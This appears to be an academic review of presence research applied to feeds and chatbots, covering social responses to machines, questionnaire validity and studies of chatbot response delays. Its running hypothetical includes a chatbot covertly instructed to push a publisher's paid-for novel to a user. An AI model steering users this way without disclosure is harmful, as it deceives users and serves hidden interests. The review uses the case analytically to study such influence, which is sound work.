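# Measuring when users stop noticing that an AI is shaping what they see

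## What it means to overlook an AI's role

Presence research is the study of how people come to respond to an experience as if the technology behind it were not there. It developed around television and virtual reality. Two kinds of AI now raise the same problem in daily life. These are recommender systems, which select and rank items such as posts, videos or products, and conversational AI, such as chatbots and voice assistants. Users usually know that software is involved but may act as though it were not. If so, they may trust the software more than it deserves or let it steer them more easily, and how much notices and labels can prevent this is an open question.

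Two cases recur below. In the first, a woman on a bus scrolls through a feed. Ranking software has chosen and ordered the items, leaving out far more than it shows. She watches a clip about knee pain, then sees her cousin's wedding, then another clip about knee pain. In the second, a man asks a chatbot to recommend a novel for a long flight. It suggests three and describes one in glowing terms, and he buys that one. Suppose also that, without his knowledge, the book's publisher pays the company running the chatbot, and the company has instructed the chatbot to favour the book.

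*Mediation* means generating, selecting or altering what a person experiences, and the software does this in both cases. Both people presumably know an AI is there. The woman would probably say that the app decides what comes next, and the man went to a chatbot on purpose. Still, each may have missed something that is hard to describe precisely.

### From remote hands to the illusion of non-mediation

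The vocabulary began with remote-controlled machinery. In *Telepresence*, an essay for *Omni* magazine, Marvin Minsky (1980) described a jacket lined with sensors and small motors. When the wearer moves an arm, a mechanical arm in another city or on another planet makes the same movement, and the wearer feels what it touches. Minsky took the name from a friend, the futurist Patrick Gunkel. Engineers already had words for such devices, but Minsky wanted one that stressed sensory feedback so good that "we won't notice any significant difference" from our own hands. He thought the manipulators used in nuclear plants at the time were little better than pliers. An engineer named Steve Moulton had done better with a rooftop camera in Philadelphia that turned whenever a person wearing a helmet turned their head. The wearer felt as if they were on the roof and found leaning over creepy.

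Minsky, then, considered it a defect for users to notice the machine. A mechanical hand that keeps reminding a surgeon of its presence is a bad tool, because the surgeon gains nothing from the reminder. Designers of virtual reality and cinema similarly wanted people to forget the equipment. That goal is less innocent for feeds and chatbots, because the system users forget about may serve someone else's interests.

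"Telepresence" was shortened to "presence" when MIT Press founded a journal of that name in 1992, and its meaning broadened. In a 1997 literature review, *At the Heart of It All*, Matthew Lombard and Theresa Ditton found six conceptions of presence, including the warmth a medium allows between people, the realism of what it shows, and the feeling of having gone somewhere else. They gathered all six under a single definition, "the perceptual illusion of nonmediation". In *Presence and Television*, Lombard, Reich and colleagues (2000) explain that "perceptual" refers to the continuous, real-time responses of a person's senses, thoughts and feelings to their surroundings. The illusion occurs when someone "fails to perceive or acknowledge the existence of a medium" and responds as they would if it were not there.

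That definition combines a failure of perception with a way of responding, which are better kept separate. Here, *presence* means a state in which a person does not perceive technology's role in an experience, even if they know about it. The *illusion of non-mediation* means responding to a mediated experience as if no technology were involved. Researchers can observe a response, but they have to infer the perception behind it.

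Lombard and colleagues had 65 students watch ten short clips on either a 12-inch or a 46-inch television. All the clips were filmed from the viewpoint of someone moving fast, such as a rider on a roller coaster or bobsled. Students who watched the large screen judged the movement to be faster, felt more physical movement themselves, and showed more electrical activity in their skin, a standard sign of arousal. But they had sensors on their fingers and a television in front of them, so they knew they were watching a picture. The study is therefore good evidence that people respond bodily to a picture of motion even when they know it is a picture, but weaker evidence that they had stopped noticing the television, since a big moving image might excite someone who is fully aware of the set.

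### A medium that vanishes and a medium that turns into someone

Lombard and Ditton held that the illusion can come about in two ways. The medium can seem to vanish, like a large open window, so that the user seems to share a space with whatever it shows. Or it can seem to be a social being rather than a medium.

The idea of a vanishing medium applies to the feed with an adjustment. Presence researchers had in mind cases where people stop noticing a screen or a headset. The woman on the bus is still aware of her phone, but she has stopped noticing that a system chooses which posts she sees. She sees the post about her cousin's wedding as news about her cousin, not as an item that a ranking system scored above several hundred others.

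The man pays close attention to the chatbot for five minutes, but he may overlook that it is a technology and take its praise of the novel as he would take the opinion of a well-read acquaintance. This is *medium-as-social-actor presence*, which means responding to the technology itself as if it were a social being. It is one kind of *social presence*, the sense of being in contact with another person or being through a technology. Social presence also includes the sense of contact people have on an ordinary video call.

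People can respond this way even to machines that don't talk well. *Presence Theory*, a 2017 encyclopedia entry by Lombard, Lee and colleagues, includes among its everyday examples people who treat their computers, toys and cars as though these had personalities and wills of their own. A chatbot gives people much more to respond to than a car does, and its makers may want them to respond. When the International Society for Presence Research, the field's scholarly association, introduced a CNN story on its website about Microsoft's plan to make its chatbot a kind of digital friend, it described the plan as an attempt to evoke this form of presence.

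*Speaking to No One* (2026), a theoretical paper on how chatbots may draw vulnerable users into delusion, argues that most people treat a chatbot as a tool and tacitly allow for its limits, and that it becomes a "quasi-interlocutor" only under some conditions. The paper does not count users, but its argument is a reason not to assume that everyone who chats with a machine mistakes it for a real conversation partner.

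As a rule of thumb, users stop noticing a feed's ranking and treat a chatbot as a social being, but there are exceptions. The man could read the chatbot's description of the novel as plain fact about the novel and stop noticing the chatbot. A user who complains that the algorithm is out to annoy her is, for a moment, treating the ranking as a person.

### The statement of 2000

The International Society for Presence Research's *The Concept of Presence* (2000) grew out of a debate that spring on an email list for presence scholars about what the concept should cover. Researchers still quote this numbered statement as a definition. It treats presence as a property of the person rather than the device. An IMAX film tends to produce more presence than a small television does, but the amount can differ between two people watching the same screen, or for one person on two occasions.

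The statement covers experience that technology generates and also experience "filtered through" it. The society meant this broadly, listing technologies from simulation rides to newspapers, paintings, hearing aids and eyeglasses. Ranking software qualifies because it mainly filters. Overlooking a technology need not hurt anyone. People forget they are wearing glasses all day and come to no harm, because the glasses are reliable. Whether the same holds for an AI depends on what the AI is doing and on trust calibration, the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is.

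Some scholars doubt that any experience is unmediated. In 1992, Jonathan Steuer proposed using "presence" for the experience of natural surroundings, where input reaches the senses directly, and "telepresence" for the experience of surroundings through a medium. Esther Milne, writing in the *Fibreculture Journal*, reports Giuseppe Mantovani and Giuseppe Riva's objection that this is a false dichotomy, because culture shapes and mediates every environment in which people communicate. The society concedes part of this in its statement, accepting that the senses mediate all experience ("first order" mediation). It reserves the term "presence" for cases where human-made technology adds a second layer and the person perceives only the first. This doesn't answer the claim about culture, but that claim matters little for feeds and chatbots. We can ask whether the woman on the bus notices what this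 particular software did without showing that she could have had an experience free of all mediation.

The society also says that presence comes in degrees. A television viewer who perceives that the images are only images on a box has none. A virtual reality user who thinks about the headset but still feels inside the scene has some. A pilot in a good flight simulator may have complete presence for short stretches. Presence also varies "instant by instant", and the society left open whether each instant has its own degree of presence or whether presence is either on or off, and only seems to come in degrees when many instants are added together. Outside events or the user's own thoughts can cause a *break in presence*, a moment when the user becomes aware of the technology again. The woman might have one when the app freezes halfway through a clip, and the man might have one when the chatbot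 recommends a novel that does not exist.

The statement's most important concession for AI is that, except in the most extreme cases, people in a state of presence can report correctly that they are using a technology. The society tentatively suggests that the mind may process an experience in parallel streams, one that registers the technology and one that does not. In virtual reality, for example, users can be aware of the equipment and still perceive a sharp object or an avatar as if no technology were involved. Elsewhere, to illustrate medium-as-social-actor presence, the society describes a computer that replies in real time, uses human language and fills a role such as bank teller or teacher. This description fits present-day chatbots better than the computers of 2000 it was written about. According to the society, even experienced users may follow social norms that people normally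 reserve for one another, including gender stereotypes, and may not realize they are doing so.

### Three levels of noticing

After this it is hard to go on treating "noticing the AI" as one thing. Three levels need separate names.

*Source knowledge* is being able to say, when asked, that an AI is involved. The society credits nearly all users with this knowledge. *Momentary awareness* is having the AI's role in mind at a given moment while using it. This needs a separate term because of the claim that presence comes and goes from moment to moment. *Influence detection* is being able to tell that the AI steered a choice or opinion, and where it did so.

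Of the three levels, influence detection has the least support in the statement. The society defines presence by a failure to acknowledge the *role* of the technology. A filter's role is to let some things through and hold others back, so a person who fully acknowledged that role should have some idea of what the filter did. But in the society's own example of full acknowledgement, a television viewer only has to see the images as mere images. That viewer could be watching the evening news without knowing which stories the editor dropped. The three-level division is therefore this report's way of organizing the literature. Presence researchers did not propose it, and someone else could reasonably divide the material differently.

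The division is useful because a person can easily have one level without another. If a researcher stops the woman on the bus and asks, she knows that software ranks her feed, so she has source knowledge. Half a minute earlier, she was laughing at a clip and not thinking about the ranking, so she lacked momentary awareness. When an advertisement for knee braces appears and she thinks of the algorithm, she has both, but she may still have no idea that her sister's posts stopped appearing a month ago. Influence detection is especially hard in feeds because the items that the software holds back leave no gap on the screen. Detection can also come late. She may realise that evening that she has spent a week watching videos about joint surgery, partly because of the feed, though this never occurred to her while she was scrolling.

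The man may remember throughout the exchange that he is dealing with a program, and may even distrust it a little. But he still does not know about the publisher's money, and he buys the book.

A customer types into the chat window on a bookshop's website and thinks a human shop assistant is replying. He notices that "she" keeps recommending one title, finds this pushy, and buys something else. He has no source knowledge, because he doesn't know the replies come from an AI. Strictly speaking, he hasn't detected the AI's influence either, because he attributes it to a person. Yet noticing the sales pitch protected him about as well as the correct explanation would have.

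The other two levels depend on source knowledge, because people can't keep an AI's role in mind, or trace a choice back to it, without at least suspecting that an AI is there. Evidence that people lack source knowledge is therefore evidence that they lack all three levels, but evidence that they have it doesn't show whether they have the other two. For example, almost everyone in a survey might answer that software picks their posts, even if almost nobody thinks about it while scrolling.

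A person can be momentarily aware of a technology and still feel presence. The virtual reality user in the society's example feels inside the scene while thinking about the headset. Likewise, the man could think "this is only a program" while feeling that it would be rude to ignore its suggestion. If a researcher asks what is on his mind, he will report the thought but may not mention the feeling.

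### Instruments made for other purposes

Researchers designed their presence instruments for people who are in a virtual scene or interacting with a partner. The presence scale from Stanford's Virtual Human Interaction Lab (VHIL) covers whether respondents felt they were in the same room as their partner, whether an avatar's body felt like their own, and how far they felt inside the virtual world. The man with the chatbot could answer the items about a partner, though he might hesitate to call the chatbot one. The woman with the feed could not answer any of them, because she has no partner, avatar or virtual world. None of the items covers whether the technology changed the respondent's mind, which is what influence detection is about.

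Presence researchers met this difficulty before, in the much smaller move from virtual reality to television. They adapted their questions by asking viewers whether the "TV-generated world" had seemed like somewhere they had visited. Lombard and colleagues objected that such questions would probably seem "odd and unnatural" to people watching television, and so produce answers that reflected the question more than the experience. They instead asked their own viewers how fast the movement was. The International Society for Presence Research's *Measures Statement and Compendium* similarly notes that a bodily or behavioural measure is useful only where it tracks presence closely. Because each measure may do so in some contexts but not others, the *Compendium* concludes that a single objective measure is unlikely to emerge.

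Applying presence instruments to ranking software is thus an extension that needs its own validation. At a minimum, scores would have to rise when people stop noticing the ranking and fall when something reminds them of it. Scores would also have to distinguish overlooking the software from enjoying the videos, since people can be absorbed in a clip while well aware of why it appeared, or bored by a feed without thinking about what is choosing it.

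## The view that overlooking AI is a form of presence

One view is that overlooking AI is a form of presence, the state in which people know a technology is there but respond as if it were not. Researchers had a concept of this state and questionnaires to measure its strength long before people took buying advice from chatbots. If the view is right, AI is a new cause of presence, and researchers already have what they need to study it.

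The best evidence for this view dates from the 1990s, when Clifford Nass of Stanford University, with Byron Reeves and other colleagues, studied how people behave towards ordinary desktop computers. In one experiment, a computer tutored people, who then rated how well it had done. Those who typed their ratings into the same computer were more generous than those who used a different one, much as people soften criticism when its target is in the room. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes another experiment, in which one computer had a female voice and another had a male voice. Participants thought the computer with the female voice knew more about love and relationships and the one with the male voice knew more about technical subjects.

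Nass called the idea *Computers Are Social Actors*, and in 1996 Reeves and Nass extended it to other media in their book *The Media Equation*. It is hard to believe that participants thought a desktop computer had a sex or feelings to hurt. They knew the source was a machine and followed the social rules anyway. Nass and Youngme Moon explained this as *mindlessness*. When a machine talks or takes turns, people follow a routine they learned with other people before asking whether it applies. Nass and Moon found no evidence that computer experts were immune. Other researchers have failed to reproduce some of these responses, but the original results explain the view's appeal. If people can respond socially to a machine while knowing what it is, a survey finding that nearly everyone knows a chatbot is a machine does not rule out social responses.

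### The Media Are Social Actors paradigm

Lombard and Xu thought Nass had produced many findings but no testable theory. As a replacement, they proposed *Media Are Social Actors*, a set of nine propositions about when and why people respond socially to a technology. Lombard had also defined presence with Ditton in 1997, and the paper treats social responses as a sign of medium-as-social-actor presence.

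The theory starts from cues, the features of a device that people can read socially. Lombard and Xu call a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape *primary cues*. Any one of these should be enough to make people respond socially, though none is necessary. *Secondary cues* include size, movement, a machine-sounding voice and language. These are weaker, and none is sufficient or necessary. To support the idea of ranking cues, Lombard and Xu cite a 1993 experiment by Nass and Steuer in which changing a computer's voice affected people's judgments more than changing the box the voice came from.

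Language looks misplaced among the weaker cues, since a chatbot that only types has little else. Lombard and Xu put it there because its effect depends so much on wording. A bottle labelled "drink me" may get more of a social reaction than one labelled "drink it". Their theory predates ChatGPT but also applies to it, because they hold that language has stronger effects when it is warm and informal or when the machine refers to itself, and chatbots do plenty of both. Lombard and Xu also hold that responsiveness should be sufficient by itself. In a chatbot, responsiveness comes from the timing of replies and from how well each one takes up the user's last message. This plausibly explains the man's exchange about the novel. But the division into primary and secondary cues then explains little about chatbots, because responsiveness, the feature that matters most, is on neither list.

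The same device can affect two users differently. Lombard and Xu expect weaker social responses from people who see humans as the most significant of all beings, and stronger ones from children and from people who want company. Experience with computers doesn't reliably weaken these responses. In one study Lombard and Xu cite, more experienced users responded more warmly to a computer's flattery. Another found that analytical people were less susceptible than intuitive ones. Responses also depend on the task, the culture, whether other people are present, and how much the user has learned about the technology. Someone who expects perfection may respond less, because each mistake reminds them that they are using a machine.

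Finally, Lombard and Xu combine Nass's mindlessness with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. Other researchers had treated the two as rival explanations, and many people anthropomorphize deliberately. Lombard and Xu distinguish *mindless anthropomorphism*, which they expect when a device has many strong cues, from *mindful anthropomorphism*, which they expect when a device has few and the user supplies the rest. A lifelike android should produce the mindless kind, while a driver who names her car is an example of the mindful kind.

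This makes the theory broader but weakens its link to overlooking. The driver knows what her car is, so if her attachment to it counts as presence, a high level of presence no longer shows that a person has failed to notice the technology. Only mindless responses are evidence of that failure, and Lombard and Xu admit that few methods can directly separate them from mindful ones. They suggest combining several methods, such as brain recordings, interviews and asking people to think aloud.

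Some of the propositions are also hard to refute. According to the first, every media technology has some potential to produce social responses. If an experiment finds that people treat a machine differently from a human, Lombard and Xu can reply that people also treat strangers differently from friends, and that adapting one's social rules is social. Other propositions are easier to refute. According to the sixth, the quality of cues matters more than their number. An experimenter could test this by giving one chatbot a human voice and another several weak cues, such as chatty wording and a moving icon, and seeing which one people treat more like a person.

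### Two cases from 2026

In spring 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published an opinion piece suggesting that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, may be conscious. He was not certain, but he found Claude's abilities hard to explain without some kind of inner experience. Koplin and Moss (2026) report in *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude* that when he suspects Claude is not conscious, he keeps it to himself "for fear of hurting her feelings". The International Society for Presence Research reprinted their essay and called the episode a compelling example of medium-as-social-actor presence.

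The remark about feelings looks like the tact that Nass's participants showed towards their tutoring computer. Koplin and Moss also give a reason to think design produces such reactions. Without conversational training, a language model just continues whatever text it receives, and few people would take it for a mind. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant that calls itself "I", inside an app that looks like a messaging service. Koplin and Moss think this role creates the impression that someone is there, and they report that about one in three chatbot users have thought their chatbot might be conscious.

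But Dawkins had hardly forgotten that he was using a machine, since he wrote an article about it. His tact has at least three possible explanations: a reflex, a joke, or a deliberate precaution because he thinks there is a real chance that Claude has feelings. Only the reflex would be mindless in Lombard and Xu's terms, so the case looks mostly mindful. That makes it better evidence that a chatbot can persuade people it has a mind than that it can make them overlook that it is a machine.

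The other case is an experiment on waiting. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 adults in the United States each do three tasks with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some people had creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and others had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend. Depending on the group, the software held back the first word of every reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, regardless of the question or the answer. After that, the text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

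Participants then rated the replies from 1 to 7. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. The 9-second group also rated the replies as more useful than the 2-second group did (6.44 against 6.19). The delay had no significant effect on trust or how people used the chatbot.

The presence society also treated this as medium-as-social-actor presence in its introduction to an essay by the technology writer Mike Elgan. In *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"* (2026), Elgan argues that people who see AI as a tool want the fastest answer, while people who see it as a kind of person assume a slower answer is better. He strongly objects to the researchers' suggestion that designers could add longer pauses for weightier questions, which he considers a trick. In his subtitle, he describes slow replies as a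 way to make people trust the answer more, but trust was one of the ratings that did not change.

The social reading is plausible, but it is not the only explanation for the data. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing, while 63 said it made little or no difference. Even those 43 may not have been treating the chatbot as a person. Companies now offer slower "reasoning" modes that do more computation before they reply. A user who thinks a longer wait probably means more computation is reasoning about the technology, and is wrong only because the experimenters added the delay. That user has momentary awareness of the AI and a mistaken belief about it.

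Evidence from ordinary use also limits the finding. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Heavy traffic at the companies supplying the models slowed some answers. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers did not do detectably better in the votes, and visitors were less likely to ask a second question after a slow first exchange. Unlike Tan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not isolate the wait before the first word, so the two results can both be true. They do rule out a general rule that people judge a chatbot's answer more favorably because it took longer.

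The way an answer appeared made a much bigger difference. The site sometimes reused a stored answer and showed it all at once instead of word by word. The same texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared word by word and 29% when they appeared all at once. A defender of the presence view could say that watching words arrive is like watching someone compose a reply. Chen and colleagues propose that visitors may credit effort they can see or find text easier to read when it appears gradually. They cannot separate these explanations with their data.

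### Why regulators might care

Andrew McStay of Bangor University argues in *The hidden influence* (2024) that people who govern media, data protection and AI should pay attention to presence because it affects people without their noticing. He illustrates presence with the difference between seeing a picture of a forest and feeling that one is standing among the trees. In his view, regulators who examine only a system's content will miss part of its effect.

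McStay's main examples are digital versions of absent or dead people. *ABBA Voyage*, a show that opened in 2022, puts digital versions of the band on stage. Björn Ulvaeus, a member of the band, described an audience that knew the band was not there but felt that it was. McStay is more worried about "ghostbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died. He recommends a "temporal firewall", a waiting period before anyone can make a ghostbot of a dead person, to protect the newly bereaved.

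The most useful part of the paper for everyday AI is a table of 18 factors of presence, each with questions that an investigator could ask. For turn-taking, the investigator asks how a system nudges a person to prolong a conversation and make it more personal, and whether this could create dependence. Another question is which parts of reality get less attention because of the technology, which applies well to a feed. Under immersion, McStay asks whether a person is being influenced without being aware of it. That comes close to influence detection, which the traditional questionnaires leave out. He also thinks it matters who owns the means of producing presence and whether their interests match the user's. In the case of the paid-for novel, an investigator who followed up that point might discover the publisher's payment.

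McStay offers arguments and examples, but no experiment showing that such an inspection would protect anyone. His idea of presence is also broader than a failure to perceive technology. It includes whatever remains of an experience after one has accounted for its meaning, such as the feeling of arriving home. A regulator could use his questions as a checklist, but they do not produce the score needed to compare two chatbots.

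### What is in the questionnaires

The *OmniPres Guide and Compendium* (van Baren and IJsselsteijn, 2004) lists 29 presence questionnaires. Of these, 17 cover only physical presence (the feeling of being somewhere), 8 cover only social presence, and 4 cover both. One of the social presence questionnaires, with 34 items, is about websites, so researchers had begun to apply the idea to software well before today's chatbots.

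The Presence Questionnaire comes from a US Army research institute. Witmer and Singer (*Measuring Presence in Virtual Environments*, 1998) developed it with 152 students who did tasks such as steering through virtual doorways or learning a route through a virtual office building. They started with 32 items and kept 19 for the score. A 2005 revision has 29 items, according to EduTechWiki's *Presence/Presence Questionnaire (PQ)*. The Slater-Usoh-Steed scale, also from virtual reality research, is much shorter and focuses on the sense of being in a place.

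The ITC Sense of Presence Inventory is the best precedent for moving a scale from one medium to another. In *A Cross-Media Presence Questionnaire* (2001), Lessiter, Freeman and colleagues deliberately kept references to particular equipment out of the items. They gave the questionnaire to 604 people who had watched IMAX films, ordinary films or television clips, or had played a racing game. Scores for physical space were highest for 3-D IMAX, as one would expect.

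The other two instruments cover social experience more fully. The Temple Presence Inventory grew out of a 103-item questionnaire by Lombard, Ditton and colleagues and covers both physical and social presence. Frank Biocca and colleagues designed the Networked Minds measure for people who communicate with each other through technology. The *Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory* includes "symmetry", or how closely the two sides' experiences match.

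| Questionnaire | Items | Dimensions | Scoring | An item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence Questionnaire | 19 in the 1998 score | Involvement and control; naturalness; interface quality | Sum of seven-point ratings | How natural did it feel to interact with the environment? |
| Slater-Usoh-Steed | 3 to 6, depending on version | Sense of being in the virtual place | Number of answers of 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale | Do you remember the virtual world more as somewhere you went than as pictures you saw? |
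| ITC Sense of Presence Inventory | 44 | Physical space; engagement; realism; negative effects such as dizziness | A separate average for each dimension, from five-point ratings of agreement | I felt as if I was inside the scenes. |
| Temple Presence Inventory | 42 | Eight, including spatial presence, several kinds of social presence, engagement and realism | A separate average for each dimension, from seven-point ratings | How often did it feel as if someone on the screen was speaking straight to you? |
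| Networked Minds | 69 in the 2001 pilot | Co-presence; social presence; two kinds of symmetry | Seven-point ratings of agreement, plus comparisons between the two sides | I could follow what my partner was thinking, and my partner could follow me. |

Several of these scores would mislead if a researcher applied them to AI unchanged. Feeling in control of events raises a person's score on the Presence Questionnaire. A woman who understands her feed's ranking and has learned to adjust it would feel more in control, so she could score as more "present" than a user who has never thought about the software. The ITC inventory's engagement score rises when people enjoy themselves, so a funny feed would score well whether or not its users had stopped noticing the selection. With Networked Minds, the man could rate how well the chatbot understood him, but a full comparison also needs answers from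 the chatbot. It could generate some, but there is no reason to treat them as reports of an experience.

Two discarded questionnaire items are an even bigger problem for the presence view, because they come closest to measuring whether people overlook a technology. Witmer and Singer asked people how aware they had been of the display and the controls. The answers had almost no relation to the total score, and they dropped the item. Lessiter and colleagues dropped "I found it easy to forget that I was watching a display" because it did not fit well with any of their four dimensions.

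A defender can fairly reply that the theory predicts this, since a person can notice a headset and still feel inside the scene. But then a high score on either questionnaire does not show that someone has stopped noticing the technology. The Presence Questionnaire still includes a related item, on how well people could concentrate on their task rather than on the equipment. There is a separate dispute over whether such questionnaires measure even the feeling of being somewhere.

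Researchers are still producing new scales. *The Fidelity-based Presence Scale (FPS)* (2025) began with 11 items developed with presence experts. After a study with 55 people, its developers kept 10, which cover interaction, scenario and display. The scale is for virtual reality, so using it for a chatbot would raise the same difficulties as using the older instruments. Developers of a scale for conversational AI would have to show that it measures whether users treat the software as a person, and not just how fluent or helpful its answers are.

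### Rewriting two items

Two existing items show how far the instruments can be adapted. In a spatial item from the ITC inventory, respondents rate how much they felt they were visiting the places shown. The Temple inventory item in the table above is about someone on the screen speaking directly to the respondent.

For the man with the chatbot, the spatial item might become "I felt I was visiting the places in the conversation." The conversation can only describe places. If the novel is set in Lisbon and the chatbot describes the city well, he might agree with the item, but he might also agree after reading the novel's back cover. His answer would reflect the description, and a researcher couldn't use it to determine whether he had overlooked the AI.

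The woman on the bus could easily answer the item "I felt I was visiting the places in my feed." She might think of the clip of her cousin's wedding and agree strongly. But she would probably give the same answer if her cousin had sent her the clip directly, with no ranking software involved. The item still measures her response to video, which is one of its purposes, but not her response to the software's selection of what she sees.

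The social item works much better for the chatbot, provided it is worded "It felt as if someone was speaking straight to me," which keeps the original point. If "the chatbot" replaced "someone," the user could agree without any social feeling, because the chatbot was in fact replying to him. If he agrees with the "someone" version, he has probably responded to the software somewhat as he would to a person. He could still agree while remembering that it is software, and his answer would not show whether he suspected that someone had paid for the recommendation.

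The same wording would not work for the feed, because the woman would think of the physiotherapist in the knee video, who looks into the camera and really is a person. To ask about the ranking, a researcher would need an item like "It felt as if the app knew me." But she can agree with that only if she has the app's choices in mind. A high score from her would therefore suggest that she had noticed the technology, whereas one from the man would suggest that he was overlooking it.

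Of the four versions, only the social item for the chatbot survives, which supports the presence view for conversational AI. The concept of a medium that seems to vanish may still fit feeds, but it needs its own item, perhaps "I felt I was just seeing what the people I follow had been doing." A researcher could test this item by showing half the users a short note on each post explaining why the software chose it. If the item works, those users should agree with it less than the other users do.

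## The view that it must be measured during use

Suppose a researcher emails the woman that evening and asks her to rate the item proposed for feeds, "I felt I was just seeing what the people I follow had been doing." She has to sum up forty minutes of scrolling in one number. She may have thought about the ranking twice, once when she saw the advertisement for knee braces and once when the app froze. Her answer will not show when she had those thoughts or how long they lasted.

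Some presence researchers consider this a reason to measure presence while it is happening, rather than rely on questionnaires that people fill in afterwards. The most persistent of them is Mel Slater, who has run virtual reality experiments since the early 1990s. He came to distrust these questionnaires, including one he had helped write.

### A real office and a colourful day

A presence questionnaire should give higher scores to people in a real place than to people in a virtual copy of it. Martin Usoh, Slater and two colleagues tested this in 2000. Ten people searched for a box in a real office, and ten others searched for it in a virtual copy. Both groups then filled in the Presence Questionnaire and the Slater-Usoh-Steed scale. Their average scores did not differ significantly on the Presence Questionnaire, and the real-office group scored only marginally higher on the Slater-Usoh-Steed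 scale.

With only twenty people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but the difference between standing in an office and looking at a computer model of one in 2000 was large. Perhaps people judge each experience against what they expect of it, so a decent virtual office gets the same ratings as an ordinary real one. Usoh and colleagues concluded that the scales may be useful when everyone is in the same kind of environment, but are doubtful for comparing different kinds. That rules out some comparisons for AI. If a chatbot user and someone messaging a human shop assistant both rate their sense of contact at 5 out of 7, they may not feel the same degree of contact.

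In *How Colorful Was Your Day?*, Slater (2004) went further and invented a mental quality, asking 74 people online about the "colorfulness" of the previous day. People who had completed more of their tasks reported more colourful days, which also tended to be good and pleasant, with little frustration. Galvan Debarba adds, in a summary of the paper, that the answers did not cluster around the middle of the scale, as they might have if the question had meant nothing to people. The invented quality produced the sort of results that presence researchers publish. Slater argued that a presence questionnaire may likewise put the idea of presence into people's heads, and that correlations among the answers are no evidence that presence played any part in the experience itself.

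This shows that plausible correlations are easy to get, not that presence is as fictional as colourfulness. The respondents may have meant something by a colourful day, perhaps just that it had gone well, but in that case the scale measured good days and not what it claimed to measure.

The same doubt applies to the one adapted item that seemed to work for chatbots, "It felt as if someone was speaking straight to me." The man may have had no such feeling until he read the question, or he may agree with it as a figure of speech. Waterworth, another presence researcher, argues that questionnaires have encouraged confusion between figurative and literal reports. A reader of *Moby Dick* who says she can smell the sea doesn't mean she perceives it through her nose. A chatbot's replies are also text, so a user's "someone was there" could be the same kind of remark.

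### Few researchers leave the questionnaires alone

The main attraction of a standard questionnaire is that everyone asks the same questions, but researchers often change them. In *Never The Same* (2024), Kukshinov, Tu and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that had used the Presence Questionnaire, the ITC inventory or a set of scales by Kristine Nowak and Frank Biocca. Researchers had modified the questionnaire in 67 of the studies, mostly by dropping questions. Only 4 of those 67 tested whether the new version still measured what the old one was supposed to measure, and 30 gave no reason for the change.

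The team then extended the review to 397 studies. *Widespread yet Unreliable* (Kukshinov, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 257 of them modified the questionnaire and that 14 of those re-validated it. Some of the changes were sensible, such as dropping questions about sound when the virtual scene was silent. But when two teams drop different questions, their scores can't be compared, and readers often can't find out what was dropped. In the larger review, 86 papers described the questionnaire only as "adapted", "based on" the original or something similar.

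Of the first 100 studies, 94 concerned extended reality, which covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. The reviewers considered only extended reality, video games and communication through computers, so a study of feeds might not have qualified. Still, they found just one study of communication through computers, probably the category closest to chatbots. Rewriting a presence scale for a chatbot is therefore a bigger change than dropping the questions about sound, and researchers have very few earlier studies to guide them.

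### The question is also a reminder

A special difficulty with AI is that asking the woman "Were you aware that software was choosing these posts?" makes her aware of it. She then has to work out whether she had the same thought on the bus. Since she has known for years that software ranks her feed, the thought will seem familiar, and she may well answer yes. The researcher would then mistake her source knowledge for momentary awareness.

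Asking people during use relies less on their memory, but reminding them of the AI does more damage. If a researcher interrupts the man at his fifth message to ask whether he has the AI in mind, he will probably have it in mind at his sixth. A researcher who asks every few minutes is studying people she keeps reminding. *A Separate Reality*, a 2022 review by Slater and colleagues, contains a similar objection, that questionnaires inside virtual reality force people to take a "meta-view" of an experience they are supposed to be simply having.

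A researcher can partly avoid this problem by asking each person only once, at a random moment, and discarding whatever happens afterwards. The question should be open, such as "What was on your mind just now?", so that it doesn't supply the answer. With several hundred users, she could estimate what share of them had the AI in mind at a typical moment. She couldn't track how any one person's awareness changed, and a user might leave out a thought that seemed too obvious to mention.

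### What questionnaires can still do

Defenders of questionnaires have decent evidence that scores change with what people are shown. Schwind, Knierim and colleagues (2019), in *Using Presence Questionnaires in Virtual Reality*, had 36 people shoot at drones in two virtual scenes, one built from plain cubes and the other detailed and realistic. Half of them answered three presence questionnaires on a virtual computer while still in virtual reality, and the other half took off the headset and answered on a real computer. Scores on all three questionnaires differed between the two scenes. Average scores did not differ detectably between people who answered in virtual reality and those who took off the headset first.

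That answers a narrow version of the complaint, that leaving the experience distorts the score. It doesn't answer Slater's objection, because people inside virtual reality read the same questions and could have got the idea of presence from them just as easily. The players also answered after about two and a half minutes of shooting, which is far easier to remember than an evening with a chatbot.

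People can also be fairly good at recalling when presence broke. In *A Qualitative Post-Experience Method for Evaluating Changes in VR Presence Experience* (2019), participants drew how their presence changed during a virtual reality session that included deliberate disturbances. They correctly placed 97 of the 118 breaks they had detected. This is evidence that memory can be useful here, but the figure leaves out the breaks they did not detect, and a technical disturbance is more memorable than a passing thought about an algorithm.

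Even the harshest reviewers want to keep questionnaires for some purposes. Kukshinov and colleagues object to treating a questionnaire's total score as a measure of presence, but they call questionnaires "irreplaceable" for measuring individual factors that contribute to presence, and for control variables. A study of chatbots, for example, would need to measure how much each user enjoyed the conversation, and asking them is the simplest way.

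### Counting breaks

Slater and Anthony Steed proposed an alternative in 2000. A person in virtual reality does a task and signals whenever they become aware of the real world again. The researchers count these breaks in presence and note when they occur. Reporting a break should not disturb presence, because the person has already lost it. The person also doesn't have to understand a researcher's vocabulary or rate a feeling with a number.

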